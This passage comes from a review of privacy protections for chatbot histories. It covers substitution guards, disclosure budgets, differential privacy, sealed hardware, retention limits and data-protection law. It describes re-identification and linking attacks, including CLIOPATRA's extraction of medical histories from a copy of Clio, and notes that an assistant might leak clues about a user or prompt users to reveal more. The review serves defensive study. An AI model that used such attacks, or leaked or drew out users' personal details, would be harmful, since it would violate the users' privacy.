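Other guards replace details as soon as they find them and remember which substitute they used. In *Whistledown*, a white paper from the company Dorcha, McMurray and Tirmazi (2025) give the example of a user who wants advice about a friend called Mary. Whistledown changes "Mary" to "Lily" throughout the conversation and restores "Mary" in the replies. It uses context to distinguish the Korean name So from the word "so", and it can add random noise to numbers. The version for individuals runs on the user's device and keeps its substitutes for one session, while the version for companies stores them for each user on a central server.

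*SurrogateShield* (2026) similarly replaces each detail with a realistic one of the same type and stores the list securely for each conversation. *PAAC* (2026), a guard for AI agents, lets users write their own policy on what counts as sensitive. A local model proposes what to hide, and ordinary software replaces everything on a growing list. If the model catches a name in the second message but misses it in the tenth, the software still masks it. The design favors masking too much over too little because users can fix an answer that masking made worse, but nobody can undo a leak.

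These lists prevent some mistakes that a filter without memory makes, such as masking a name once and missing it later. They also keep long conversations readable. But they only record which words to replace, and don't track how many people fit the remaining details. For example, Lily's friend may still be identifiable as the only ferry commuter in the region who has twins and plays the trombone.

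Consistent placeholders also did little to stop a provider from linking anonymous conversations to known users. Pham and colleagues tested a scrubber from OpenAnonymity, an anonymous-access service, that replaces identifiers with fixed labels and removes signatures, emoji and catchphrases. It had a negligible effect on how many users an attacker could find. The test put the scrubber at a slight disadvantage, because detected PII had already been removed from both sets of conversations, leaving less of the material it handles best.

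Pham and colleagues also had software group anonymous conversations by author, without naming anyone. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, it scored 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for random grouping. This is far from reliable, but it means that people using a guard that keeps no memory between sessions cannot assume the provider is unable to link those sessions.

*Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) keeps private documents away from the cloud. A small local model reads them, while the cloud model receives only a version of the request that the user has approved, perhaps just the question. The two models exchange signals for each word of the answer, which can also leak private data. In some existing similar systems, the local model might send the cloud a draft such as "Yes, your balance of $12,480 covers it". *Answer-Only Disclosure* adds a ledger to track leakage.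 The approach suits questions about a bank statement or a medical letter better than a chat history, where the questions themselves reveal personal data.

### A disclosure budget

A guard can also set a limit in advance and block any disclosure beyond it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed such a limit in *PlanTwin* for AI agents that work on private files. A cloud model plans the work without receiving the files. It gets a short entry for each one, listing details such as its type (code, log or document), its role (for example, a login module) and the kinds of content in it.

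Revealing a file's type adds 0.5 to the total, its role adds 2, each kind of content adds 1, and each link to another file adds 3. Software on the user's machine tracks what the cloud model has received about each file and rejects any request that would take the total over the limit. Unlike CAMP's score, the budget blocks a disclosure that would exceed the limit, so nothing needs to be rewritten afterwards.

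Yu and colleagues also measured how quickly combining these vague fields identifies a file. An attacker received one entry and had to pick the matching file from 15 candidates.

| What the attacker used | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guess) | 6.6% |
| Type | 33.5% |
| Type and role | 78.6% |
| All disclosed fields | 94.1% |

With 30 candidates, the attacker using all the fields was still right at least 88% of the time. This is good evidence that combinations of fields identify things that no single field does, at least among a few dozen files. But Yu and colleagues ran the attack without the budget, so they showed why a guard needs a limit but didn't test whether theirs is low enough. Type and role together use only 2.5 units of the budget, and they already let the attacker match correctly nearly four times in five.

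Overall, the budget reduced the quality of the plans only slightly, from 0.773 to 0.767 on a scale from 0 to 1, when the software kept running totals across 58 tasks. Quality fell more on coding tasks, from 0.753 to 0.520, because those tasks repeatedly used the same files. By the end, the session had used up the budgets in all ten areas of work, and the software had excluded eight files completely.

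A chat history would be harder to protect this way, because nearly every message concerns the same person. Once the budget ran out, the user could get no more personal help, and resetting it wouldn't erase what the provider already had. The amount each disclosure deducts from the budget would also have to reflect real people instead of types of field. Yu and colleagues suggest that a stronger version could track k, the number of matching candidates, during the session. For chats, this would need something like BRANCH, which estimates k from a text, but its estimates are too rough to show exactly when only a few people still match.

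### An audit that considers combinations

A language model can also assess a combination of details without a formula. *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) used one to audit 100,342 conversations that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot users had shared through public links. The team removed the chatbots' replies and replaced recognisable data such as email addresses with coded placeholders. A model running on their own computer then looked for 44 kinds of personal data, assessed whether quasi-identifiers in the text could together identify someone, and rated the risk.

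The model found problems in 8,131 conversations, about 8%. Most of the problems (76%) were low-risk, and location was the most common category. Three experts checked 200 of the conversations. The model flagged 69 of the 100 that the experts considered a problem and 14 of the 100 that they did not. It was weakest on personal profiles, which it found 40 times, compared with an average of 68 for the experts. It often missed job titles and employers when recognising them took several steps of inference, and these are the details that matter most for accumulation.

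The audit also doesn't combine details across the whole of a long conversation. The software splits anything over 20,000 characters into pieces of about 15,000, the model rates each piece separately, and the highest rating becomes the final one. If a user mentions a rare disease in the first piece and a small employer in the fourth, the model never processes the two together. The conversation is rated harmless if each piece looks harmless on its own, which is the same flaw a per-message filter has.

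Only about 2% of the conversations were long enough to need cutting, but 20% of these had a problem, roughly 2.5 times the rate in the rest. The long conversations also contained several times as much text, so the higher rate doesn't show that people become more careless as they go on. But 60% of the disclosures in them came in the last quarter of the user's messages. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that users may gradually lose sight of privacy, and also note that a task may require more specific details towards the end.

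If disclosures come late, a guard that starts in the middle of a conversation can still prevent many of them. Late disclosures would be consistent with the early leakage in the donated histories, because the audit counted disclosures in single conversations, while Zaman and Garimella measured what a model could infer across a person's whole history. A guard would have to address both disclosures within a conversation and inferences from the whole history.

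The experts also noticed some private details in the chatbot's replies, which the audit had removed. These details appeared, for example, because the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A guard that reads only the user's messages would miss them too.

### Guards for what an assistant already holds

Some guards that follow a whole conversation can stop an assistant from telling a third party too much, but they don't limit what the provider learns from the user. *NEUROFILTER* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) considers a questioner who tries to extract a diagnosis from an assistant with access to medical records by asking a series of harmless-looking questions. The filter tracks how the model's internal activity changes from turn to turn and raises an alarm if it drifts towards a disclosure. *PrivDrift* (2026) tests whether a model will repeat a secret that the user gave earlier in the same conversation.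 *AgentSocialBench* (2026) found that privacy instructions reduced oversharing by agents, but recipients could still infer private facts by combining what the agents shared.

### The designs compared

The last column of the table includes only results that bear on privacy, not on cost or the quality of answers.

| Design | What it detects | What it remembers | What it changes | What researchers have measured |
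|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Guard | Secrets and inferable facts, as judged by a local model | A condensed version of the conversation | Shortens and splits requests, and chooses who receives them | 420 of 3,250 planted secrets got through; no test of inference across messages |
| CAMP | Types of data that Presidio finds | Types and values, until the session ends | Rewrites the conversation once the score reaches a threshold | Four synthetic conversations; no attack on the rewritten text |
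| Consistent substitutes (Whistledown, SurrogateShield, PAAC) | Names and other listed or user-defined data | Which substitute stands for which value | Replaces each detail when it first appears | A similar scrubber had a negligible effect on linking conversations to users |
| PlanTwin | Fields that describe a file | The total disclosed about each file | Refuses to reveal more once the budget runs out | An attacker matched 94.1% of files without the budget; no attack with it |
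| *Chatbot Confessions* audit | 44 kinds of data, and combinations within one piece of text | The highest rating and the categories found in each piece | Nothing, because it runs afterwards | It found 69 of 100 problem conversations, with 14 false alarms among 100 others |

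## Mathematical privacy bounds, sealed hardware and shorter retention

Filters and conversation-level guards work only if software detects what is revealing, and nobody can predict how much it will miss over a thousand messages. *Differential privacy* adds random noise to data before release, without needing to detect what is revealing. The amount of noise sets a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn from the release, whatever outside information they have. The limit weakens at a calculable rate as a history grows.

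### Noise in a single message

Chatbot users need the *local* form of differential privacy, in which software on their own device adds the noise before the provider receives anything. Call this software M. It satisfies differential privacy at level ε if, for any two messages x and x′ and any output y,

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = y]

In terms of Bayes' rule, e^ε is the largest likelihood ratio that a noisy message can have, which is 1.65 at ε = 0.5. A reader who gives a user a 10% chance of having diabetes could therefore raise that to at most 15.5% after one noisy message. For a yes-or-no answer, the software achieves ε = 0.5 by sending the true answer 62% of the time and the false one 38%. A smaller ε means more noise and more protection.

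Researchers have added such noise to text in several ways. Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy*, replace individual characters at random and rely on the chatbot to repair the damage. In their example, the chatbot restored "cbrr/MpondenXe" to "correspondence", but turned "W_rlan", a garbled form of the name Harlan, into "Halld". The chatbot tends to recover common words but not rare names, so the method can hide direct identifiers without having to find them. It would do little to protect the invented hospital worker, because the chatbot could restore common words such as "ferry", "twins" and "brass band".

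Other methods convert each word to an embedding, add noise to it, and send either the noisy embedding or the real word nearest to it. DP-Prompt has a local model paraphrase the whole text, choosing its words partly at random.

Methods that use embeddings often rely on *metric* differential privacy, which replaces e^ε with e^(ε·d), where d is the distance between the two original inputs. This makes messages with similar meanings hard to tell apart but gives less protection to very different ones. In an example from Ganesh and colleagues, noise replaces the name of a medicine with that of a similar drug, so the provider can't be sure which drug the user takes but can still guess the illness. Values of ε are also hard to compare because the protection depends on d, so ε = 3 in one paper may protect far less than ε = 3 in another.

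### How the limit grows with the history

Suppose the software adds fresh, independent noise to each of n messages. For any claim H about the user, such as that she is the trombonist on the band's website, the limits for the separate messages multiply:

Pr[y₁, …, yₙ | H] / Pr[y₁, …, yₙ | not H] ≤ e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(nε)

The new odds are therefore at most the old odds times e^(nε). The table shows this limit at ε = 0.5 per message for a reader who initially gives the claim a one-in-a-million chance of being true.

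| Messages | Odds multiplied by at most | Highest possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 0.00016% |
| 10 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 20 | 22,000 | 2.2% |
| 28 | 1.2 million | 55% |
| 40 | 485 million | 99.8% |

In the worst case, 28 messages are enough to single out one person in a million, because e^(0.5n) reaches a million at n = 27.6. Counting in bits gives the same answer, because each message can reveal at most 0.72 bits (0.5 divided by the natural logarithm of 2) and about 20 bits are needed.

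This is an upper limit, which a reader would reach only if every message pointed to the same person as strongly as the noise allows. Some messages, such as a question about pancakes, don't point to anyone. But for a history of a thousand messages, the limit is e^500, which offers no protection. To keep the total ε at 1, the software would have to give each message an ε of 0.001, and a yes-or-no answer would then be true only 50.025% of the time.

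Mathematicians have proved tighter limits for cases where ε is small. These allow a small probability δ that the limit fails. The best-known result, the advanced composition theorem, gives a total of

ε√(2n ln(1/δ)) + nε(e^ε − 1)

With 1,000 messages at ε = 0.01 and a δ of one in a million, the formula gives a total of about 1.8, compared with 10 from simple addition, so the odds can rise about sixfold instead of 22,000-fold. For 28 messages at ε = 0.5, however, it gives 23, which is worse than the simple total of 14. *DP-Fusion* (2025) also describes Rényi differential privacy, a different measure of loss that can be added up over repeated releases and often gives a tighter total. The total still grows under all of these methods.

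### Protecting a message or protecting a person

A privacy guarantee covers a particular unit, such as a word, a message, a conversation or everything one person has written. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) distinguishes example-level privacy, which hides whether a dataset includes one example, from user-level privacy, which hides all the examples from one user. User-level privacy fits chat histories better, because a person's messages have much in common. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), most papers on generating synthetic text with differential privacy don't discuss the unit, which suggests that they protect single examples.

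Ganesh and colleagues argue that a privacy guarantee for a whole chatbot conversation requires so much noise that the text becomes useless, while a guarantee for each word seldom hides a fact that the words convey together. The composition table supports the first point.

Even noise that protects only one query can make a model's answers much less accurate. *Ask in the Crowd* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested five earlier methods on real questions from WildChat at ε = 3. Qwen3-32B answered 72.6% of the questions correctly without noise and 21.4% to 43.8% with it.

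Their own method, DP-SPD, kept accuracy at 72.6%. It splits a query in two, has a small local model write several fake endings, adds noise to everything, and sends the real query in a shuffled batch with the fakes. With 29 fakes in each batch, GPT-4o-mini picked out the real query 10% of the time, about three times the rate of random guessing. It also recovered about half of the original query's tokens (words or parts of words), which left much of the content readable.

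Liu and colleagues analysed only single queries. In a long history, a provider could look for recurring subjects. A fake question about a trombone might appear once, but real questions about the ferry, hospital and twins would recur for months.

### Adding the noise once

Noise protects less when questions are repeated, in practice as well as in theory, because independent errors average out. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 60 invented firms that each asked 16 questions about the same product. The simulated provider knew typical prices and margins for each industry. When a tool called Preempt added fresh noise to each amount of money at ε = 2, the provider estimated the firm's profit margin to within five percentage points in 18.9% of cases after one question and 51.1% after all 16. Estimates from industry statistics alone were that close in 20%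 of cases, so a test with one question would have found no leak.

*Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with health measurements from a US survey. An attacker who knew population statistics could reconstruct a value with an average error of 10.2% from one noisy copy and 3.2% from 16.

Their remedy, RootGuard, adds noise to each value once, stores the result and uses it for every later request. Any calculation that uses only the noisy value keeps the original guarantee (the *post-processing* property), so sixteen requests reveal no more than one. RootGuard also calculates related figures from the stored values, such as a user's body mass index from the noisy height and weight. Adding fresh noise to the true index would give the service more information about both measurements.

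Li, Zhao and colleagues tested a different disguise, which replaces numbers but keeps their order, and measured the benefit of reusing it. Over 16 questions, the attacker's success rate rose by 30 percentage points when the software chose a new disguise each time and by 0.6 points when it kept the same one. Reuse is safer because each new disguise gives the provider another independent view of the same numbers.

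Reuse works for facts that a user repeats, such as a salary or a weight. It can't help with the hospital worker's four questions, because each one revealed something new. An unusual number that stays the same for years might also help a provider link sessions.

This method is more promising for an assistant's stored profile, because the same facts go out with many requests. *Profile-DP* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lets users mark which facts to share and which to withhold. The software replaces each withheld fact with a randomly picked broad category, such as an occupation group, and categories closer to the truth are more likely to be picked. Reusing one release for many requests does not increase ε, but each new release adds its own ε to the total.

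In tests on 500 requests and profiles derived from WildChat, the main version of the method kept 89% of the facts that users wanted to share. Methods that rewrote the whole profile kept at most 18% when they disclosed no more than it did. The released profiles still revealed up to 35% of the withheld facts, exactly or in substance.

The mathematical guarantee covers less than these results may suggest. It treats the request and the shared facts as public, so a question about sleeping after night shifts would be sent unchanged. The tests used total budgets from 2 to 8,192. At a budget of 2, the odds can rise about sevenfold. At 64, the limit is already far too high to be meaningful, so any protection has to come from how the method behaves in practice. If the main version chooses categories to suit each request, it has to make a new release rather than reuse the old one.

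### Local models

A model that runs on the user's device needs no noise, because the messages don't leave the device. Local processing hides them from a chatbot provider, trackers on its website and a court that orders the provider to hand over its logs. It doesn't hide them from malware or from a partner who knows the passcode. If the program saves its chats, anyone who steals the device while it's unlocked can read the whole history. Many of the public privacy tools that Ganesh and colleagues reviewed run locally, but none uses differential privacy.

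The main drawback of running a model on the user's own device is that it is less capable, since the largest models don't fit on a phone or laptop. Some services therefore handle simple tasks on the device and send harder ones to servers. The Siri that Apple announced in June 2026 works this way, according to The Next Web, which reports that Siri's largest model has 1.2 trillion parameters and runs in Google's data centres. A long or difficult question about someone's health might therefore leave the phone.

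### Sealed processors

A *trusted execution environment* is a sealed area of a processor. The hardware encrypts the area's memory and isolates it from the rest of the machine, so the company running the server can't read the data inside. Before sending anything, the user's device checks a signed statement from the hardware about which software is running there, a step called *attestation*. Google uses this arrangement in *Private AI Compute* to run its Gemini models in the cloud.

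Sealed hardware runs only slightly slower when it is well configured. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a speed loss of about 1% to 3% in a well-configured system and 30% to 40% with standard settings. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in a low figure, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also reports a loss of under 7% for a small model and almost none for a larger one. It also says that chip makers achieved such speeds partly by giving up resistance to physical attacks, so users still have to trust anyone with physical access to the server.

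Blocking the operator's access to chats is different from not storing them. A forum comment quoted by InfoQ (2026) calls these "zero operator access" and "zero data retention". A company that promises only to keep no logs can still read a message while processing it. Sealed servers prevent this, but the company may still store encrypted chats for as long as it likes.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* lists stateless computation as a core requirement, meaning the server uses a request only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* reports that the requirement still applies now that Apple also uses Google's data centres. However, according to AI Directory, Siri's conversation logs are still kept on the user's device and in an iCloud account with end-to-end encryption.

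A sealed service with persistent memory also builds up a profile of the user. It has to decrypt its notes inside the sealed area whenever the model needs them, and the model can then use everything in them. The operator can't browse the notes, but someone who gets into the user's account can ask the assistant what it remembers. Sealing the server doesn't stop the assistant from passing on clues about the user in messages to other people, or from prompting the user to reveal more.

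Attestation identifies the software that is running but doesn't ensure that it keeps users' data private. A program that sorted users into advertising groups and sent the results outside the hardware would still pass attestation if it were the approved program. Independent experts therefore need to be able to inspect the program and check what it sends out.

### Computing on encrypted text

Cryptography can hide the text from the provider without relying on a sealed chip. With *homomorphic encryption*, the provider runs the model on encrypted text and returns an encrypted answer that only the user can decrypt. With *secure multi-party computation*, several servers each process a share of the data that is meaningless by itself. The text stays hidden as long as the servers' owners don't combine their shares.

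Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation are still too slow for a chatbot, according to *OTRO* (2026), which considers sealed processors the most practical option. Ganesh and colleagues say homomorphic encryption works fairly well for addition and multiplication but poorly for other steps in a language model, such as the attention mechanism that relates words to one another. Multi-party computation needs constant traffic between the servers, and a company would have to let independent organisations help run its model.

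If these methods became fast enough, a provider could serve a user for ten years without reading any of their messages. It might still see when and how often they used the service. The user would also still have a readable history, unless they chose not to keep one.

### Deleting the record

The simplest way to limit what a chat history reveals is to keep less of it. If a provider erased every chat after 30 days and stored no notes, a thief who copied its records on any single day would find at most one of the hospital worker's four details, because the worker mentioned them months apart. Any one of those details fits thousands of people. If the provider kept chats for a year, a thief in October would get all four and could probably single out the worker.

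Shorter retention limits what someone who steals the stored chats can learn, and this protection doesn't weaken over the years because the number of stored messages stays roughly constant. It also doesn't reduce the quality of the answers. But a month of chats may be enough to reveal broad attributes such as the user's country, which a model could often infer from the earliest part of the donated ChatGPT histories.

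Providers' policies allow much longer records. In 2025, OpenAI kept chats until the user deleted them and then normally erased them within 30 days. Anthropic's August 2025 terms allowed it to keep data for five years if users let it train on their chats, and for 30 days if they didn't. Google's Gemini deleted activity after 18 months by default, but kept human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. Companies often change these periods, so these figures may be out of date.

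Deletion also doesn't reach data that has already left the service, such as conversation titles collected by trackers, emails an assistant has sent, or copies other people have made of a shared chat. It doesn't undo training on the text. If an advertiser has guessed from a chat that someone has diabetes and put them in a group for people with the condition, deleting the chat doesn't remove them from the group. Courts can also suspend deletion. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that its users had deleted, and the order applied for several months. An assistant's notes about a user may also outlast the chats they came from, in which case a short retention period for chats leaves the user's profile in place.

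Users can split up their chat history themselves by using temporary chats, separate accounts or several providers. This helps only while nobody links the accounts. A shared phone number would link them, and writing style and recurring subjects sometimes can.

### Publishing only totals

A provider can also keep the chats and publish only patterns across many users, for instance that many people ask about shift work. Anthropic does this with Clio, renamed Anthropic Insights in 2026. A language model describes what each user wanted, leaving out personal details. Other software groups similar descriptions and discards small groups. A model then summarises each remaining group, and another checks the summaries for private information. Anthropic states that Clio gives its employees no access to raw conversations.

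*Clio* (2024) audited 5,000 conversations and found no private data in the summaries. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups run studies with the system and published the combined data. Its auditors couldn't re-identify anyone.

However, these protections rely on the models' judgement and set no mathematical limit on what can leak. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed on a local copy of Clio, not the live system, that an attacker could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted synthetic chats. The share fell as the number of chats grew. They argue that the audit didn't consider an attacker with these abilities. They reported the risk to Anthropic, which acknowledged it and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access.

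Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built *Urania*, a similar system with a differential privacy guarantee. It adds noise when it forms the groups, counts their members and chooses their keywords. A language model then writes each summary from the keywords alone, so the guarantee holds regardless of what the model writes. Noise does far less damage to data about groups than to a single message, because a count of 10,000 people is still useful if it is off by ten.

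But the guarantee covers only one conversation, and the privacy losses add up for anyone who has many. If each conversation has an ε of 1, the limit for a person with 20 of them is e^20, or about 485 million. *How to DP-fy Your Data* describes two ways to protect the whole person. The publisher can keep only one text from each user, or include several and calculate the noise for all of them together.

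## How data protection law treats what can be inferred

Most privacy laws stop applying once nobody can identify the people in the data. The definition of "identifiable" can therefore determine whether a company that removes the names from its users' chats may keep the text indefinitely, sell it or publish it. European law bases this definition on what a reader could realistically find out. The main US law on health data provides a list of identifiers to delete, and California law counts some inferences as personal information in themselves.

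### When a history without names is personal data in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers organisations based in the EU, and those elsewhere that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. It doesn't cover purely private activity, so it doesn't apply to someone who reads their partner's chats. Article 4(1) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Under Recital 26, an explanatory note in the law, a person is identifiable if the organisation or anyone else could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time and the available technology.

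In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted draft guidance on this test. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) define identifying someone as distinguishing them from others in a way that allows them to be treated differently. This doesn't require a name. On a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, "the person in a black suit who is also walking a dog" identifies someone if only one person fits. An advertising company that uses a code to track a browser across websites also identifies the browser's user, because it can choose which adverts that person sees.

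In deciding whether someone is identifiable, a method of identification doesn't count if it is impossible, takes disproportionate effort, or is illegal and the ban works in practice. Web searches and hiring a specialist do count. The EDPB warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try, and it doesn't treat a promise in a contract as equivalent to a legal ban. It also expects AI agents to make identification cheaper. In the experiments on forum users, each attempt cost a few dollars at most, which is hard to call disproportionate.

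For a dataset to count as anonymous, the risk of identification must be insignificant for everyone in it, though it doesn't have to be zero. If one person remains identifiable, the whole dataset counts as personal data unless its holder handles that person's part separately. This is a demanding standard for a public collection of chats. However, a method doesn't identify anybody if it gets one answer right without showing which one, so an attacker whose guesses are mostly wrong may not meet the legal test for identification.

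### Singling out, linking and inference

Regulators have used three tests for anonymity since 2014, when the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, issued an opinion on anonymisation. The tests are whether a reader can single out one person's record, link records about the same person, or deduce an attribute with significant probability. Under the opinion, if a company kept the identifiable records and gave someone else a copy without names, the copy remained personal data.

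The 2026 draft keeps the three tests but narrows the one on inference. An inference must now be "specific", meaning that it concerns an identifiable person, and "meaningful", meaning that it relies on that person's data and could affect their rights or interests. One way to check whether it relies on their data is to remove their record and repeat the inference. If the inference works equally well, it comes from knowledge about people in general. Differential privacy is based on a similar comparison.

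The condition that the person must be identifiable matters a great deal for chat histories. A model that correctly guesses a writer's country, sex and age bracket still leaves perhaps millions of people who fit the description. Zaman and Garimella, who measured such guesses, rightly criticise the assumption that text is anonymous under Recital 26 once names are removed, since the recital never made removing names sufficient. But their experiment doesn't show that any of the writers was identifiable. A writer would be identifiable only if someone could narrow the group much further, or already had a way to reach the writer, such as an advertising cookie.

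The draft is meant to replace the 2014 opinion, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Consultation closed on 30 October 2026, and the final text may differ.

### The same text can be personal for one holder only

The draft also reflects a court ruling issued after the 2014 opinion. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, invited comments from former shareholders and creditors. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each name, and kept the key that matched codes to names. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

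The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case, EDPS v SRB, in September 2025. According to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), the Court held that an opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it, but that pseudonymised data isn't always personal data for whoever receives it. If Deloitte had no realistic way to identify the writers, their comments could be anonymous for Deloitte but still personal data for the SRB. The SRB still had to tell the writers about Deloitte, because that duty arises when an organisation collects the data and depends on what that organisation knows.

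A chatbot provider that has a user's email address holds personal data, however bland the messages are. A company that runs the model on the provider's behalf can't call the text anonymous either, because the EDPB judges anonymity by what the provider knows. For an independent researcher who receives only the text, its status is assessed separately. The comments in the SRB case were free text, like chats, but the legal argument was about the codes that linked the comments to their writers. The content of a chat history can identify its writer even if nobody has a key to such codes.

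### Sensitive facts that a reader can deduce

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. An organisation generally needs explicit consent or another listed exception to use them. Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including the name of a spouse or partner. The EU Court of Justice held that the extra protection applied because a reader could deduce an official's sexual orientation from the two names, even though the declaration didn't state it.

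In the Lindenapotheke case in 2024, the Court went further and held that an online order for pharmacy-only medicine is health data even if the customer might be buying it for someone else. A probable inference can therefore be enough, but the Court has not said how probable it must be. In the earlier diabetes example, questions about rice, numb feet and eye tests raised the probability in steps from 10% to 75%. A lawyer could argue that the chat became health data after any of the three questions.

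### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 4(1) in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the amendment, data would not become personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. This resembles the SRB ruling, but the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject it because it went beyond the case law and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data, according to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*.

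National governments have mostly sided with the regulators. A compromise text in May 2026 dropped the amendment (Truth on the Market, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026). In September, governments considered a narrower rule, under which pseudonymised data would not count as personal data for an organisation that could not identify the individual (Tar, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, 2026). The position they agreed in October keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

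None of this is law yet. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the final negotiations can begin only after that. Marina Kaljurand, one of the members leading the Parliament's work, also opposes changing the definition. Rudl adds that the governments' text would let companies train AI on personal data, even without pseudonymising it, if they have a "legitimate interest" and people can object.

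### Two routes under HIPAA

The United States has no general federal privacy law. HIPAA, the main law on medical records, covers most healthcare providers, health insurers, the clearinghouses that process their claims, and contractors that handle patient data for them. It applies to a question about numb feet that a patient asks their hospital's own chatbot, but not to the same question typed into an ordinary ChatGPT account.

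An organisation covered by HIPAA can de-identify records in two ways. Under *Safe Harbor*, it deletes 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient or the patient's relatives, employers and household members. These include names, email addresses, most places smaller than a state, and all dates about the person except the year. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone. Official guidance interprets "actual knowledge" narrowly, so knowing about research on re-identification isn't enough to count.

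Under the *expert determination* route, a specialist in statistical methods must conclude that the risk of identification is "very small", even if the data is combined with other information the expected recipient could reasonably obtain. The specialist must document the analysis, but the law sets no numerical limit for the risk. This route can account for combinations of ordinary details, whereas Safe Harbor mainly requires removing a fixed list of identifiers.

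### California's rule on inferences

California's Consumer Privacy Act protects the state's residents and applies to for-profit businesses with annual revenue above about $26.6 million, as well as smaller ones that trade in personal data on a large scale. Its definition of personal information explicitly includes inferences drawn from other personal information to build a profile of someone's characteristics, preferences, behaviour or abilities. If a provider infers from a user's chats that she is pregnant and adds this to an advertising profile, the inference is her personal information even though she never stated it.

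In 2022 California's attorney general concluded that people who ask a business what it knows about them are entitled to see the inferences it has made about them, including those drawn from public sources. The business doesn't have to reveal the trade secrets behind those inferences. The right to deletion is weaker because it covers only information collected from the consumer, and a business can argue that it generated the inference itself.

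### The four details under each rule

Suppose the provider gives a researcher the invented hospital worker's four questions, marked as coming from one person but without account details. The provider keeps the originals. Suppose also that each law in the table applies.

| Rule | Are the four questions still personal data? |
|---|---|
| 2014 opinion | Yes, because the provider still has the originals |
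| GDPR after the SRB ruling | Yes for the provider, and probably for the researcher, who can search for the band |
| HIPAA, Safe Harbor | Probably not, once the exact dates are gone |
| HIPAA, expert determination | Probably yes, because the writer is almost certainly the only person who fits |
| California | Probably yes, and so is any profile the provider infers from them |

The two HIPAA routes lead to opposite results for the same text. Safe Harbor ends with a catch-all for any other unique characteristic, which a cautious lawyer might apply to the combination of the worker's details. But none of those details is unique by itself, and the example in the official guidance is a single fact, that a patient is the current president of a state university.

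Under European law, the answer depends on whether the researcher knows that one person asked all four questions. The EDPB defines a record as all the values known to relate to the same individual. If the provider mixed the questions in with other people's and removed the link between them, the researcher would have four records, each fitting at least 2,000 people in the region. If the provider kept the link, the questions would form one record that probably fits only the worker. Deleting the code that connects a user's chats may do more for anonymity than deleting another dozen words, at least until someone links the chats again by style or subject.

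### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

A copyright lawsuit in New York has tested how much protection de-identified chats get in practice. The New York Times, the Daily News and other publishers want to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their journalism, and on 7 November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to give them 20 million de-identified consumer conversations. Another order gave the same logs to the plaintiffs in a related class action, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025).

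eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that OpenAI argued 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case and offered to search for the relevant ones instead. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* reports that OpenAI told the court nobody would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, and that the newspapers replied that a protective order already restricted how they could use the logs. The article also points out that OpenAI might have avoided the problem by collecting less data and keeping it for a shorter time.

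District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026. Mondaq's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* reports that he called users' privacy interests "sincere" but found three safeguards adequate: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of personally identifiable information, and the protective order. OpenAI had removed or masked personal details in the text (Belanger, 2026, *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*).

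Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* disputes that the chats are anonymous. It cites a conversation in which a user asked for help with a police complaint and gave enough detail about their family for a reader to find them quickly. It also warns that a reader of 20 million records could cross-reference facts between chats.

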